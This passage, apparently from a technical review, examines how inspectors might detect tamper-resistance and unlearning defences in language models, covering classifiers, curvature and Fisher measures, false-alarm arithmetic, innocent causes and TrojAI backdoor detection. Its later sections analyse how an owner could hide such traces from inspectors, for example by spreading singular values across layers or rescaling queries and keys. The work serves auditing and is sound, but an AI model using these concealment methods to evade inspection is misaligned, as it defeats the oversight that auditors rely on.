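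For each original model and its unlearned version, the team collected answers to 2,900 hazardous questions and 2,900 MMLU questions, then trained classifiers to predict which of the two models had produced an answer. One type of classifier used the answer's text, and the other used the model's final-layer activations as it wrote the answer. The team tested both types on 355 new questions from each of three sources: the hazardous exam, MMLU and a collection of ordinary chat prompts. The table gives the accuracy for RMU, where guessing would score 50%.

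| Model | Text, hazardous questions | Text, MMLU | Text, chat prompts | Internal activity, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6% to 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.4% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3% to 99.2% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% to 100% |

The paper's abstract reports detection accuracy of over 90% even on unrelated prompts. Accuracy was that high for every model when detection used internal activity, but when it used the text of RMU models, only Yi-34B reached that level, and only on MMLU. An inspector would have learned almost nothing from Zephyr-7B's answers alone unless they asked about the suppressed topic.

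Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. That may be true, but the four models they tested differ in family and RMU settings as well as size. On unrelated questions, the 14-billion-weight model was slightly harder to classify than the 8-billion-weight one. MMLU results for the 7- and 8-billion-weight models differ by 25 points despite their similar size.

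NPO was much easier to detect. A classifier given only the text was at least 98.9% accurate for every model and type of question. Often no classifier would be necessary. For an ordinary MMLU question, the NPO version of Yi-34B produced a string of meaningless placeholder tokens, and its MMLU score was 31 points below the original model's. But the NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B lost only 5.5 points, and the classifier still identified its MMLU answers 99.7% of the time. RMU lowered MMLU scores by between one and four points.

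These figures are for single answers, but an inspector can collect hundreds. Classifier accuracy averaged 67.6% on Llama's chat answers. If it were 67.6% for both kinds of model and mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The main problem is that each classifier learned from one original model and one unlearned version of it, so it may have learned to distinguish those two models without learning anything general about unlearning. Collecting more answers does not solve this. The experiments include no harmlessly fine-tuned versions, so the classifiers might flag those as well.

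The best evidence for a general signal comes from testing classifiers on models they weren't trained on. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of Zephyr, Qwen or Yi were right 94% to 99% of the time on one another's models and 75% to 82% of the time on Llama. The classifier trained on Llama was right 49% to 58% of the time on the other three, which is close to guessing. An inspector therefore wouldn't know how well a classifier would work on a new architecture.

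It is surprising that any of the classifiers transferred so well. Channel 12 in one model needn't correspond to channel 12 in another, and some models produce longer lists of activity values than others, so the team had to compress the longer lists or pad the shorter ones with zeros. Perhaps the classifiers picked up something simple, such as the overall strength of the activity. Also, half of the test questions were hazardous, and RMU models often answer those with gibberish. The transfer results don't give a separate figure for unrelated questions, which an inspector without hazardous data would need.

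Chen and colleagues also looked for where the two versions of a model differ. They recorded internal activity during 3,000 MMLU answers and measured it along the directions in which it varied most. NPO had clearly shifted the activity in the final layer. RMU showed no clear shift there, but it had clearly shifted the activity in the middle layers it edited, such as layers 13 to 15 of Yi-34B. TAR's random-vector stage resembles RMU but acts on every layer, so it could plausibly leave a stronger trace. But TAR's later rehearsal of attacks might change that trace, and the classifiers have only been tried on RMU and NPO.

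SpecDef is a clear exception because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding, so no classifier that reads only answers could be expected to detect it.

The same paper reports the entropy of each model's next-token prediction after a question, which an inspector could measure on a single model without training a classifier. Entropy was lower on hazardous questions than on MMLU questions for all four original models, and higher for all four RMU versions. For Llama, unlearning raised the average from 4.4 to 7.3 on hazardous questions and from 5.6 to 5.8 on MMLU.

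TAR maximises entropy on hazardous text, so it should produce an extreme version of this reversal. A data-filtered model might show it too, since next-token entropy is also higher on subjects missing from the training data. Only the MMLU questions came with answer options, so an inspector would need control models to establish the normal entropy for each format. Entropy close to zero would be harder to attribute to missing training data. After a hazardous question, the NPO versions of Zephyr and Llama put almost all the probability on one next token, although their answers were useless.

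### Telling resistance from collapse

Fine-tuning can also fail because the owner has already ruined the model. Ataee and Triantafillou designed TRIAGE partly to distinguish this kind of damage from more local changes. It requires the parent model and uses the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient for each weight. If *F* is the list of these averages for one kind of text, the change is

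‖*F*_parent − *F*_submitted‖ / ‖*F*_parent‖

For example, if *F* has two entries that go from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), the change is 0.5 divided by 5, or 10%. TRIAGE compares this percentage change across text on the suppressed topic, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the changes were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so the effect mostly stayed within the field. With gradient ascent, they were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%. TRIAGE calls a model "globally destructive" if the change on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.

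The two researchers then fine-tuned 11 of their 12 unlearned models on a fixed budget and measured how much accuracy the models regained on the hazardous questions.

| Effect of the unlearning method | Number of models | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large change on the topic, little on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large change on general text | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

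The three models at the top had never lost the knowledge, so there was nothing to regain. The three at the bottom had fallen to about the level of guessing and stayed there. They had lost most of their general ability, so fine-tuning had little to build on. An inspector who looked only at the hazardous exam would think those three resist fine-tuning as well as TAR does.

Among the eight models that had not collapsed, larger changes in Fisher information on the hazardous topic were associated with greater recovery, with a correlation of 0.76. Three of the eight had barely changed and had nothing to recover, which weakens this evidence. TRIAGE also measures changes in curvature, but these were 22% to 29% even for the three barely changed models, so differences of that size are probably estimation error. The effect of an unlearning method can also vary between models. RMU left Qwen3-32B almost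 unchanged, but on Zephyr-7B it affected the neighbouring subjects at least as much as the target.

Even without the parent model to compare against, an inspector can recognise a collapsed model by testing it on ordinary text. Gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity on general text about a thousandfold, an obvious change. TAR is harder to recognise because it does substantial general damage without destroying the model. A better test for TAR is whether the model can still learn something harmless, as its biosecurity version did with economics. A collapsed model would be unlikely to learn as much from a similar amount of training.

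## How often would such tests be wrong?

Nobody appears to have published error rates for a detector of tamper-resistance training. The available evidence comes from studies with other aims, such as finding traces of unlearning or detecting backdoors.

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals, and these are the closest thing to a validated detector. Their eight unlearned models are too few to estimate how often a classifier would misjudge a new model. Accuracy also depended on the questions used in training. A text classifier for the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on answers to hazardous questions, was right 95.5% of the time on new hazardous questions but 51.8% of the time on MMLU questions. Training on both kinds of answer raised the MMLU figure to 78.9%. Changing the classifier's design made little difference, and two alternatives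 reached 81.2% and 76.5%.

People who did not build the detector should also measure its error rates. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences against fine-tuning, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. A detector's published accuracy could similarly fall when other teams test it.

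### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose 10% of the models an inspector sees have had tamper-resistance training, and a test detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 with the training and 45 of the 900 without it. A flagged model would therefore have a 67% chance (90 in 135) of having had the training. The test would clear 865 models, 10 of which had the training, so a cleared model would have a 1.2% chance of having had it.

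In general, if *p* is the share of models that are defended, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

chance that a flagged model is defended = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

chance that a cleared model is defended = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

A negative result is much weaker evidence if owners know about the test and hide the traces. If hiding them cuts the detection rate to 20%, the test clears 80 of the 100 defended models along with 855 undefended ones. A cleared model then has an 8.6% chance of being defended, barely below the 10% chance before the test. Positive results also become weaker evidence, because the test still flags 45 undefended models. Only 20 of the 65 flagged models, or 31%, are defended.

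The 10% starting figure is an assumption, and it matters as much as the test. The false-alarm rate stays at 5% in the next table.

| Share of models defended | Detection rate | Chance defended if flagged | Chance defended if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 46% |

An inspector would probably use the test mostly on models that score badly and learn slowly. Defended models should be more common in that group, so 50% might be a reasonable starting estimate of their share. But the group also contains more of the honest models likely to cause false alarms, such as those trained on filtered data. If the test wrongly flags 30% of the undefended models in this group, a positive result means a 75% chance that the model is defended, not 95%. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary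 models would therefore make the inspector too confident.

### Innocent causes

Honest developers do many things to a model that could leave similar traces.

| Trace | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|
| Unusual weights or singular values | Pruning, quantisation, merging, an unusual optimiser |
| Flat loss around the submitted weights | Sharpness-aware training |
| Slow fine-tuning | Filtered data, distillation, training only some of the weights, the order of the training data |
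| A large distance or loss barrier between the model and its parent | Pruning, merging, retraining from scratch |
| Poor or strange answers on one topic | Privacy or copyright unlearning, filtered data, ordinary safety training |

*Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster, and can move it very far from its parent. When Chen and colleagues, who proposed FRAG, unlearned facts from the smaller Llama-3.2 model, selective pruning moved it an average distance of 120.6, while four gradient-based methods moved it between 0.57 and 0.88. Selective pruning is an unlearning method, but pruning for speed also removes many weights and should produce large distances too. An inspector who ranked models by distance would therefore place a harmlessly pruned model far above most unlearned ones.

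Quantisation changes the weights differently. Rounding to four bits leaves at most 16 different values in each block of weights that shares a scale. If the developer later converts the model back to 16 bits, the file looks ordinary but the gaps between values remain. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns that pruning and quantisation can either imitate or hide the weight patterns that backdoors leave. The report covers TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, funded teams to detect backdoors, or *trojans*, in trained models.

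The choice of optimiser can also affect the weights. Eilertsen and colleagues could identify a network's optimiser from its weights, so a detector whose controls were all trained with AdamW might flag a model trained with Muon that has no tamper resistance. *Sharpness-aware* optimisers look for weights where the loss stays low even after a small step in the direction that raises it most. Developers use them to improve performance on new data, but they should also flatten the loss around the final weights. Chen's FRAG team lists a sharpness-aware form of unlearning among the defences against relearning, so developers might use the technique for either purpose. A high loss on the target data would point to a defence, since ordinary sharpness-aware training flattens the surface where the loss is low.

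Merging averages the weights of two or more models, so the merged weights can be far from those of each original model. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model refuses questions about pathogens, the new one may learn little about pathogens and behave like a model trained on filtered data. It could then look defended, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology texts.

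Training only part of a network can also make it hard to fine-tune. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*. They chose 70% of a model's weights early in training, updated only those, and left the rest at their random starting values. They released all the weights without revealing which they had trained. After full fine-tuning on judging whether a sentence answers a question, their 1.1-billion-weight model scored 63.8%, compared with 79.4% for a normally trained one.

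Other researchers train sparse parts of networks to save computation, so a model without tamper-resistance training could show the same trace. The trace might be weaker in such a model, because Wang's team found that choosing the 70% at random made the model easier to fine-tune than choosing it by their method. The experiment was also very small. The team's settings work out at about 164 million tokens of pretraining, less than 1% of what Glarou and Jaggi used for a model of similar size. Before fine-tuning, both models scored about 50% on the task, which is no better than guessing. The effect may be different in a well-trained model.

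The order of the training data is an even more ordinary cause. Rosati and colleagues report in their paper on removing information that this order can change how quickly a model recovers a capability, even when the weights contain the same amount of information about the data. A developer who put scientific papers early in pretraining could therefore unintentionally affect a relearning test.

Ordinary safety training can also change how a model responds to fine-tuning. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, it had opposite effects on Qwen3 and Llama 3, apparently for different reasons. Post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often and gave worse answers when they complied. In the Llama models, refusal rates were similar, but the post-trained versions gave better answers to harmful requests. An inspector who learned from Llama models what post-training normally does would therefore expect the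 wrong change in Qwen3.

Unlearning has legitimate uses unrelated to weapons, such as removing personal information or copyrighted books. A classifier that flagged a model as unlearned after such a use would be correct, but an inspector who took the flag as evidence of tamper-resistance training would be wrong. Knowing which topic the owner had suppressed would help. In their work on unlearning traces, Chen's team tried to identify the topic from the model's predictions, using measures such as entropy and the probability of the most likely tokens. With thresholds taken from a single unlearned model, they could tell whether a question belonged to the suppressed topic more than 70% of the time. But all their models had unlearned the same hazardous material, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a model that had unlearned, for example, a set of novels.

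### How many control models are enough?

An inspector can measure the false-alarm rate only on control models. Suppose the test flags none of 20. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)²⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 14%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would pass all 20 models 36% of the time. At a rate of 14%, a positive result in the first example would mean a 42% chance that the model is defended, not 67%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 controls without a single false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

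The detection rate has the same problem. Hossain and colleagues tested five publicly released defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If a trace detector flagged all five, the inspector could conclude only that it detects at least 55% of such models, again with 95% confidence. Even that conclusion assumes the five are a random sample of the defended models an inspector might meet, which they are not.

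These calculations also assume that the controls are independent. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one model share most of their weights, so if the test works on one, it will probably work on the others. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a standard approximation treats the 20 models as about two independent ones. A test that raises no false alarms on two models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

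A small collection of networks may be enough to train a detector. In one TrojAI experiment on small image classifiers, a detector that used sorted weights reached an AUC above 0.95 after training on 20 networks. Measuring its error rate precisely would still require many more networks that it had not trained on.

An inspector may be unable to get even 20 controls for a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time. A good control should have a similar architecture, size and training data, and the same amount of post-training. The closest candidates are usually earlier versions on the owner's servers, but these are likely to be near copies of one another, and the inspector has to trust the owner's account of how each one was trained. Training independent controls would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run.

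Inspectors need ordinary models for comparison even when a trace appears across billions of weights. Wang's team argue that outsiders can't identify their frozen weights, because the gradients of frozen and trained weights overlap too much, but an inspector only needs to know whether the model as a whole is unusual. Suppose the average gradient size in a defended model is a tenth of a standard deviation below normal. The inspector would learn almost nothing from a single weight, but an average over 10,000 independent weights would be ten standard errors below normal. To use this difference, the inspector must know the normal average, and there may be no suitable model to measure it on. Wang's loss-surface plot also lacks a baseline, because it compares trained and untrained directions only within a defended model. It therefore can't show how often an ordinary model would look just as steep.

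Results from models with about eight billion weights may not apply to much larger ones. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models with 32 and 70 billion weights, and harmful training worked at least as well on them as on the 8-billion-weight versions. However, these larger models were undefended, so the experiment doesn't show what a defence would look like at that size.

False alarms could increase with model size partly because larger models have more weight matrices that might look abnormal by chance. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with seven large weight matrices each, or 224 in total. If each matrix in an undefended model had an independent 1% chance of looking abnormal, 89% of such models would have at least one that did. For the 70-billion-weight version, which has 560 matrices, the figure would be over 99%. An inspector can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold, but choosing it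 properly again requires control models of the same size.

TrojAI's results also suggest that detectors may not transfer well. Teams submitted detectors in a series of rounds, and the organisers tested them on hidden models. One linear classifier that read only the weights reached an AUC of 0.96 in an object-detection round but 0.52 in a later one, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another method reached 0.93 in that later round, so detection was possible. When the organisers ran image-classification detectors on models from other rounds, many did badly, although some teams' later entries transferred better. A new architecture may not be the main difficulty. In one image-classification round, architecture changed the detectors' accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but the teams had developed those detectors for that round. The analysis also covered about 300 models, while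 roughly 900 million combinations of settings were possible. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

A detector with a good AUC can also give unreliable verdicts on individual models. AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but an inspector with only one model needs a reliable probability or threshold. In a TrojAI round on game-playing agents, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89, but its probabilities received an average penalty of 0.69, the same as if it had given every model a 50% chance of containing a trojan. The penalty was that high because the classifier was often far too confident when it was wrong.

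### Would several tests be better than one?

Two tests can be much more informative than one if they make different mistakes. The next table uses the original figures: 10% of models are defended, and each test detects 90% of defended models with a 5% false alarm rate. The correlation applies separately among defended and undefended models.

| Correlation between the tests' errors | Chance defended if both flag the model | Chance defended if both clear it |
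|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.2% |

If the two tests' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, an undefended model that one test wrongly flags has about a 53% chance of being wrongly flagged by the other. If the correlation is 1, the second test rules out none of the first test's false alarms.

Many of the tests proposed for tamper-resistance training would probably give false alarms on the same models, because they respond to the same innocent causes. For instance, filtering biology out of the training data could raise a model's loss on hazardous text, lower its virology score and slow its fine-tuning. Suppose 4% of undefended models are filtered in a way that triggers every test. Adding more tests may remove other false alarms, but it can't bring the false-alarm rate below 4%. If 10% of all models are defended, and the combined tests still detect 90%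 of those, a model that tests positive has at most a 71% chance of being defended.

A better second test would therefore be one that can rule out the most likely innocent cause of the first result. One of the TrojAI teams did this for image classifiers with a method called Ex-Ray. When a scanner finds a pattern that makes a classifier mistake one kind of object for another, the pattern may only reproduce a natural difference between them. If Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, putting Brian's nose on a photograph of Alex will change the classifier's answer without any backdoor. Ex-Ray compares the suspicious pattern with the natural differences between the two classes and dismisses it if they largely match. It improved the overall accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. An inspector who suspects data filtering could likewise average gradients over more examples, which helped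 the filtered model in tests by Rosati and colleagues but not most of the defended ones.

Using different kinds of test could also save time. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with a quick weight-based test, then using a slower method to look for the trigger, because a weight classifier gives only a probability that a backdoor exists. But a defended model that the first test misses never reaches the second. If each test detects 90% of defended models and their errors are independent, the sequence detects only 81%.

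A second test does little to restore confidence in a negative result if the owner has learned to evade both. If each test detected only 20% of defended models, a model that passed both would still have a 7.3% chance of being defended if the tests' errors were independent, and an 8.6% chance if both tests always missed the same models.

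## Could an owner remove the traces and keep the resistance?

An owner who knows what inspectors look for could try to hide it. Whether that works should depend mostly on why the trace is there. SpecDef's enormous singular values are a *causal* trace because they make fine-tuning fail, so removing them should also remove the resistance. TAR lowers scores on general knowledge, but the lower scores don't slow learning. An owner could in principle remove this *incidental* trace without losing any resistance.

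The same property of the weights can cause resistance in one kind of model and only accompany it in another. In the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested, moving the weights further from the original seemed to produce the resistance, while in language models distance hardly predicted it. The best evidence comes from removing a suspected cause and testing the model again. Nguyen and colleagues did roughly this when they trained BECON models without the plateau penalty. Most of the protection disappeared on Llama-2-7B but not on Qwen2-7B, so the plateau was probably a cause of resistance only in the Llama model.

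### Extreme curvature has to come from the weights

Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems about defences that work by raising curvature. The first assumes a feed-forward network whose inputs have a maximum length and whose activation functions never have a slope or second derivative much above 1. In such a network, a change can raise curvature, measured by the Hessian's largest singular value, above any chosen level only if it alters the weight matrices.

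The proof works by elimination. Each block of the Hessian is a product of factors that come from the input data, the activation functions and the weight matrices. If inputs have a length of at most 10 and the other factors in a block multiply to at most 50, no choice of data can raise that block above 500. The activation functions have a similar ceiling, so only the weights can make the block grow without limit.

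Language models approximately fit these assumptions. Their token embeddings have a maximum length, and common activation functions are close enough to the required form. Attention and normalisation layers need extra conditions, such as that normalisation never divides by a number close to zero. The team acknowledges that counterexamples may exist, but expects them to need "a very exotic architecture".

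If the theorem applies, an owner who relies on extreme curvature has to leave its source in the weights, where an inspector can calculate singular values. But the theorem doesn't cover moderate increases in curvature or defences that flatten the loss.

### Spreading out the stretch

The second theorem bounds the number of extra layers needed to undo such a defence. Let *M* be the largest singular value in any of a network's *n* weight matrices. Adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* linear layers is enough to reduce the largest singular value to the *k*-th root of *M* without changing what the network computes.

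To see why, take one singular value *s* and split it between two matrices as *r* and *s*/*r*. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, so *r* = √*s*. With *k* matrices, each gets the *k*-th root of *s*. If training can tolerate singular values up to *r*, the number of matrices needed in place of each original one is

*k* = log *M* / log *r*, rounded up.

With *r* = 300, undoing a singular value of a million takes three matrices per layer. If an owner squares that value to a trillion, undoing it still takes only five.

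The repair of a stretched Llama-3.1-8B layer described earlier was one of a series of tests that varied the multiplier and kept the learning rate at 0.00003. The third column of the table is calculated from the first two.

| Multiplier | Layers added | Multiplier per matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | Collapsed |
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 | Reached 62% in 130 steps |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | Collapsed |
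| 1 million | 2 | 100 | Reached 60% in 100 steps |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1,000 | Collapsed |
| 1 billion | 3 | 178 | Reached 61% in 30 steps |

The unstretched model took 80 steps. Across all results, training worked whenever each matrix's share of the multiplier was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. The total stretch made no difference once enough matrices shared it, as the theorem predicts.

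Stretching every layer of SmolLM2-360M made the defence harder to undo, because even moderate stretches multiply from one layer to the next. Undoing a multiplier of one million required about six times as many weights as the stretched model had, and ten million required about ten times as many. The reported time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That increase is affordable for a small model but would be a serious expense for a very large one.

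An owner could also hide a singular value of one million by dividing it among several matrices, so that none of them stood out. But the same operation restored fast training in the table, so an owner who hides inflated singular values this way will tend to lose the resistance. This is an inference from the theorem and the experiment, since Rosati and colleagues did not try to make SpecDef hard to detect. They mention that a stealthy version may be possible.

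A smaller multiplier can work if it applies to more layers. The team stretched layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a thousandfold, then fine-tuned the model to answer harmful requests. Only some runs collapsed with one stretched layer, but with ten, every run collapsed at learning rates of 0.000002 and above. But a thousandfold stretch is still very easy to detect, and the tenfold stretch described earlier made fine-tuning faster. The published results include no model whose singular values look normal and whose curvature still stops training.

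The effect also depends on which matrix is stretched. Stretching a single attention output or value matrix ten-thousandfold kept the score for harmful answers at 0.06 or below in early, middle and late layers. Stretching a feed-forward "up" matrix in a middle or late layer left the score at about 0.55. An inspector with little time could start with the attention output and value matrices.

### Could a model resist without any causal trace?

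Most existing defences seem to flatten the loss instead of raising curvature, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its theorems cover them. According to the main text, any method that lengthens harmful training is open to the layer-splitting attack, but according to an appendix, the framework does not rule out the existing defences as a class. The appendix's position is safer, because both theorems concern only the largest singular values.

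A more general argument follows from a bound in the later paper by Rosati and colleagues on removing information. It uses the steepness ratio from the section on gradients, which is the squared gradient norm divided by twice the remaining loss gap. Suppose that during training this ratio never falls below *μ* and the curvature never exceeds *L*. If the learning rate *η* is at most 1/*L*, the loss gap after *t* steps is at most

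(1 − *ημ*)ᵗ × (initial gap)

For example, if the steepness ratio is at least 1 and the curvature is at most 100, a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the gap to an eighth of its initial size within 207 steps.

If the same reduction takes more than 20,000 steps, then somewhere along the route the steepness ratio must be about a hundred times lower than in the example, or the curvature a hundred times higher, or some mix of the two. An owner who made both look normal along the whole route would therefore have removed the resistance. The team presents the bound as a limit on how long an attack can take, and applying it to concealment is a further inference.

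The bound covers only plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, and it doesn't determine where the trace must be. An owner can leave the submitted weights on an ordinary slope and start the plateau further on, as some existing defences seem to do. A model trained on filtered data might also have low steepness without tamper-resistance training, so even if the trace is unavoidable, it may not be distinctive.

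### Changing the curvature without changing the model

As the *abx* example showed, two models with the same outputs can have very different curvature. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows the same for larger networks that use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it makes the curvature a hundred times smaller for the first layer's weights and a hundred times larger for the second layer's.

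If anyone can make the loss surface around a model as sharp as they like without changing the function it computes, raw sharpness can't explain how well the model performs on new data. This is an objection to the idea that models in flat regions perform better on new data, and also to an inspector treating raw curvature as a property of the model's abilities.

Llama's activation function doesn't scale in this way, but an owner can still rescale the queries and keys in its attention layers. To slow down the unfiltered model described earlier, Rosati and colleagues divided its queries by 24 and multiplied its keys by 24. For plain gradient descent, if a rearrangement multiplies the weights by a matrix *A*, training the new version is equivalent to training the original with every gradient multiplied by

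*P* = *A*⁻¹(*A*⁻¹)ᵀ

So an owner can deliberately change raw curvature with a single pass through the weights, but this has limited use for hiding resistance. If the rearranged model had normal steepness and curvature all along the training route, the bound above would apply and plain gradient descent would work well on it. The owner could make one summary number look normal, such as the largest curvature at the submitted weights, but that would fool only an inspector who measured nothing else.

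An inspector might also be able to see the rearrangement. In the example, it shrinks the query weights relative to the key weights by a factor of 576. The inspector could undo this particular change by rescaling both to the same size before measuring anything, but the balanced version doesn't necessarily learn fastest. The filtered model in the same study learned faster when the team multiplied its queries by 8.

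Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig offer a more principled answer in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces under Reparametrization* (2023). They argue that the apparent inconsistency comes from forgetting how one measures distance between sets of weights. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and a loss of ½(*w* − 1)², so that the curvature is 1. Recording the weight in units a tenth as large changes it to 10*w* and the curvature to 0.01. A step of length 1 in the new units has length 0.1 in the old units, and so a squared length of 0.01. Dividing the new curvature by this squared length gives the original curvature of 1.

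For many weights, a matrix *G*, called the *metric*, records how to measure distance. Multiplying the weights by *A* turns *G*⁻¹*H* into

*A*(*G*⁻¹*H*)*A*⁻¹

which has the same eigenvalues. An inspector who used those eigenvalues instead of the Hessian's would get the same answer however the owner had scaled the weights.

The inspector still has to choose the metric *G*. It should come from the model's predictions, because the inspector can't rely on the owner's units, and a common choice is the Fisher information. However, if the inspector calculates the Fisher information and the Hessian on the same text, the two matrices will often be nearly equal, because for a language model's usual loss the Fisher information is the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian. Their ratio would then be close to 1 in most directions, whether or not the model has a defence.

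An inspector could avoid this by calculating *G* on harmless text and *H* on target text. This is only a proposal, but the result would measure how sharply the target loss curves for a given change in the model's ordinary predictions.

In practice, *G* also has no inverse, because the weights can move in some directions without changing any prediction, and the Fisher information in those directions is zero. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of *G*. But the effect of a fixed constant depends on the units of the weights, so the result again depends on how the owner scaled them.

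A small experiment in the earlier paper by Rosati and colleagues may show this effect. They trained a three-layer network to separate two intertwined spirals of points, using several optimisers that account for curvature. One was the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information and should be insensitive to the scale of the weights. After SpecDef, its best learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.00000001, and its best damping rose from 0.1 to 3. Damping could explain part of the failure, although SpecDef also adds weights rather than only rescaling the existing ones. KFAC, which approximates the same method, needed only a learning rate ten times lower and damping ten times higher. The later paper leaves open how well a defence could hold against attacks that ignore the arrangement of the weights.

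An invariant measure would also miss resistance that comes only from the arrangement of the weights. If an owner has slowed fine-tuning by rescaling the model's queries and keys, the eigenvalues of *G*⁻¹*H* stay the same, but AdamW may still work poorly on the weights the inspector received. The inspector therefore needs the raw measurements to predict how fine-tuning those weights will go, and the invariant ones to judge whether another arrangement would be easier to fine-tune.

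### Wearing down incidental traces

An owner has more freedom to remove traces that don't cause the resistance. Training could penalise the distance from the parent model, or any drop in general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues recovered most of TAR's lost MMLU accuracy by giving tamper resistance less weight, which reduced resistance modestly. No published result rules out a defence without such side effects, and SpecDef already comes close on ordinary benchmarks. Still, an owner can only penalise traces they have thought of, and each penalty competes with the tamper-resistance loss.

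The other option is to keep training on harmless data until the traces fade. A simple example in the later paper by Rosati and colleagues suggests what would happen. A model has one weight, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. It trains once on an example with the label +1 or −1, then on many examples with the label 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first example moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, and every later example shrinks it by 10%. After 50 of them, the weight is about 0.0005 from zero. The first example now has almost no effect on the model's output, but its label can still be read from the sign of the weight.

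In a larger network, a small early change shrinks at different speeds in different directions. Each later step multiplies it by roughly

1 − (learning rate × curvature)

where the curvature is that of the later data. At a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred steps reduce the change to 37% of its size where the curvature is 1, but leave 99.99% of it where the curvature is 0.0001. Harmless training should therefore wear down traces that affect harmless text and barely touch those that affect only the target topic.

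Further training might remove the odd answers to ordinary questions but leave the resistance, which presumably depends on how the model handles the target topic. But in the attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues that began with harmless text, the hazardous knowledge largely came back unless TAR's training had included that sequence. An owner who cleaned up a model this way would have to check that the defence still worked.

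Research on identifying language models offers some support for the idea that traces persist in rarely used parts of a model. In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) identify a model by its responses to very unlikely prompts. They reason that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles common language, so its responses to unlikely prompts receive little training signal. Across four model families, these responses stayed stable through ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and quantisation. A specialised hazardous topic might also be rare enough in harmless data for traces of tamper-resistance training to survive, but the study didn't look for such traces.

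Chen and colleagues tested whether their text classifiers could still tell unlearned from original versions of Llama-3.1-8B after another language model paraphrased their answers. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every set of questions for models unlearned with RMU, and it stayed above 98% for those unlearned with NPO. An owner would therefore gain very little by only paraphrasing the model's answers.

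The team also sampled several answers to each question and counted the classifier as correct if it got any of them right. This raised its accuracy on chat prompts for RMU from 67.6% with one answer to 74.6% with five. The rise is not evidence of robustness, because this measure cannot fall as answers are added. It is also surprisingly small, since the figure would be over 99% if the classifier's mistakes on the five answers were independent. The classifier evidently tends to make the same mistake on every answer to a question, so an inspector gains more by asking new questions than by repeating old ones. Neither test changes the model's weights, so neither shows whether the traces would survive further training.

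The best evidence that traces persist in the weights comes from work on identifying a model's ancestor. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers trained a base model on web text, then continued training it on either children's stories or computer code. They did the same with a second base model started from different random weights. Their fingerprint identified the true descendant after training on either stories or code. Several older methods mostly detected whether two models had trained on similar text, so they failed on the code. The researchers also applied their method to descendants of Llama-2-7B that had been trained on a further 5 million to 500 billion tokens.

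*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses simpler statistics. It takes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gives four sequences across the layers. It then rescales each sequence to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Doubling every weight in the model doubles the standard deviations but leaves the rescaled sequences the same. An owner could still change the sequences by rescaling some layers more than others.

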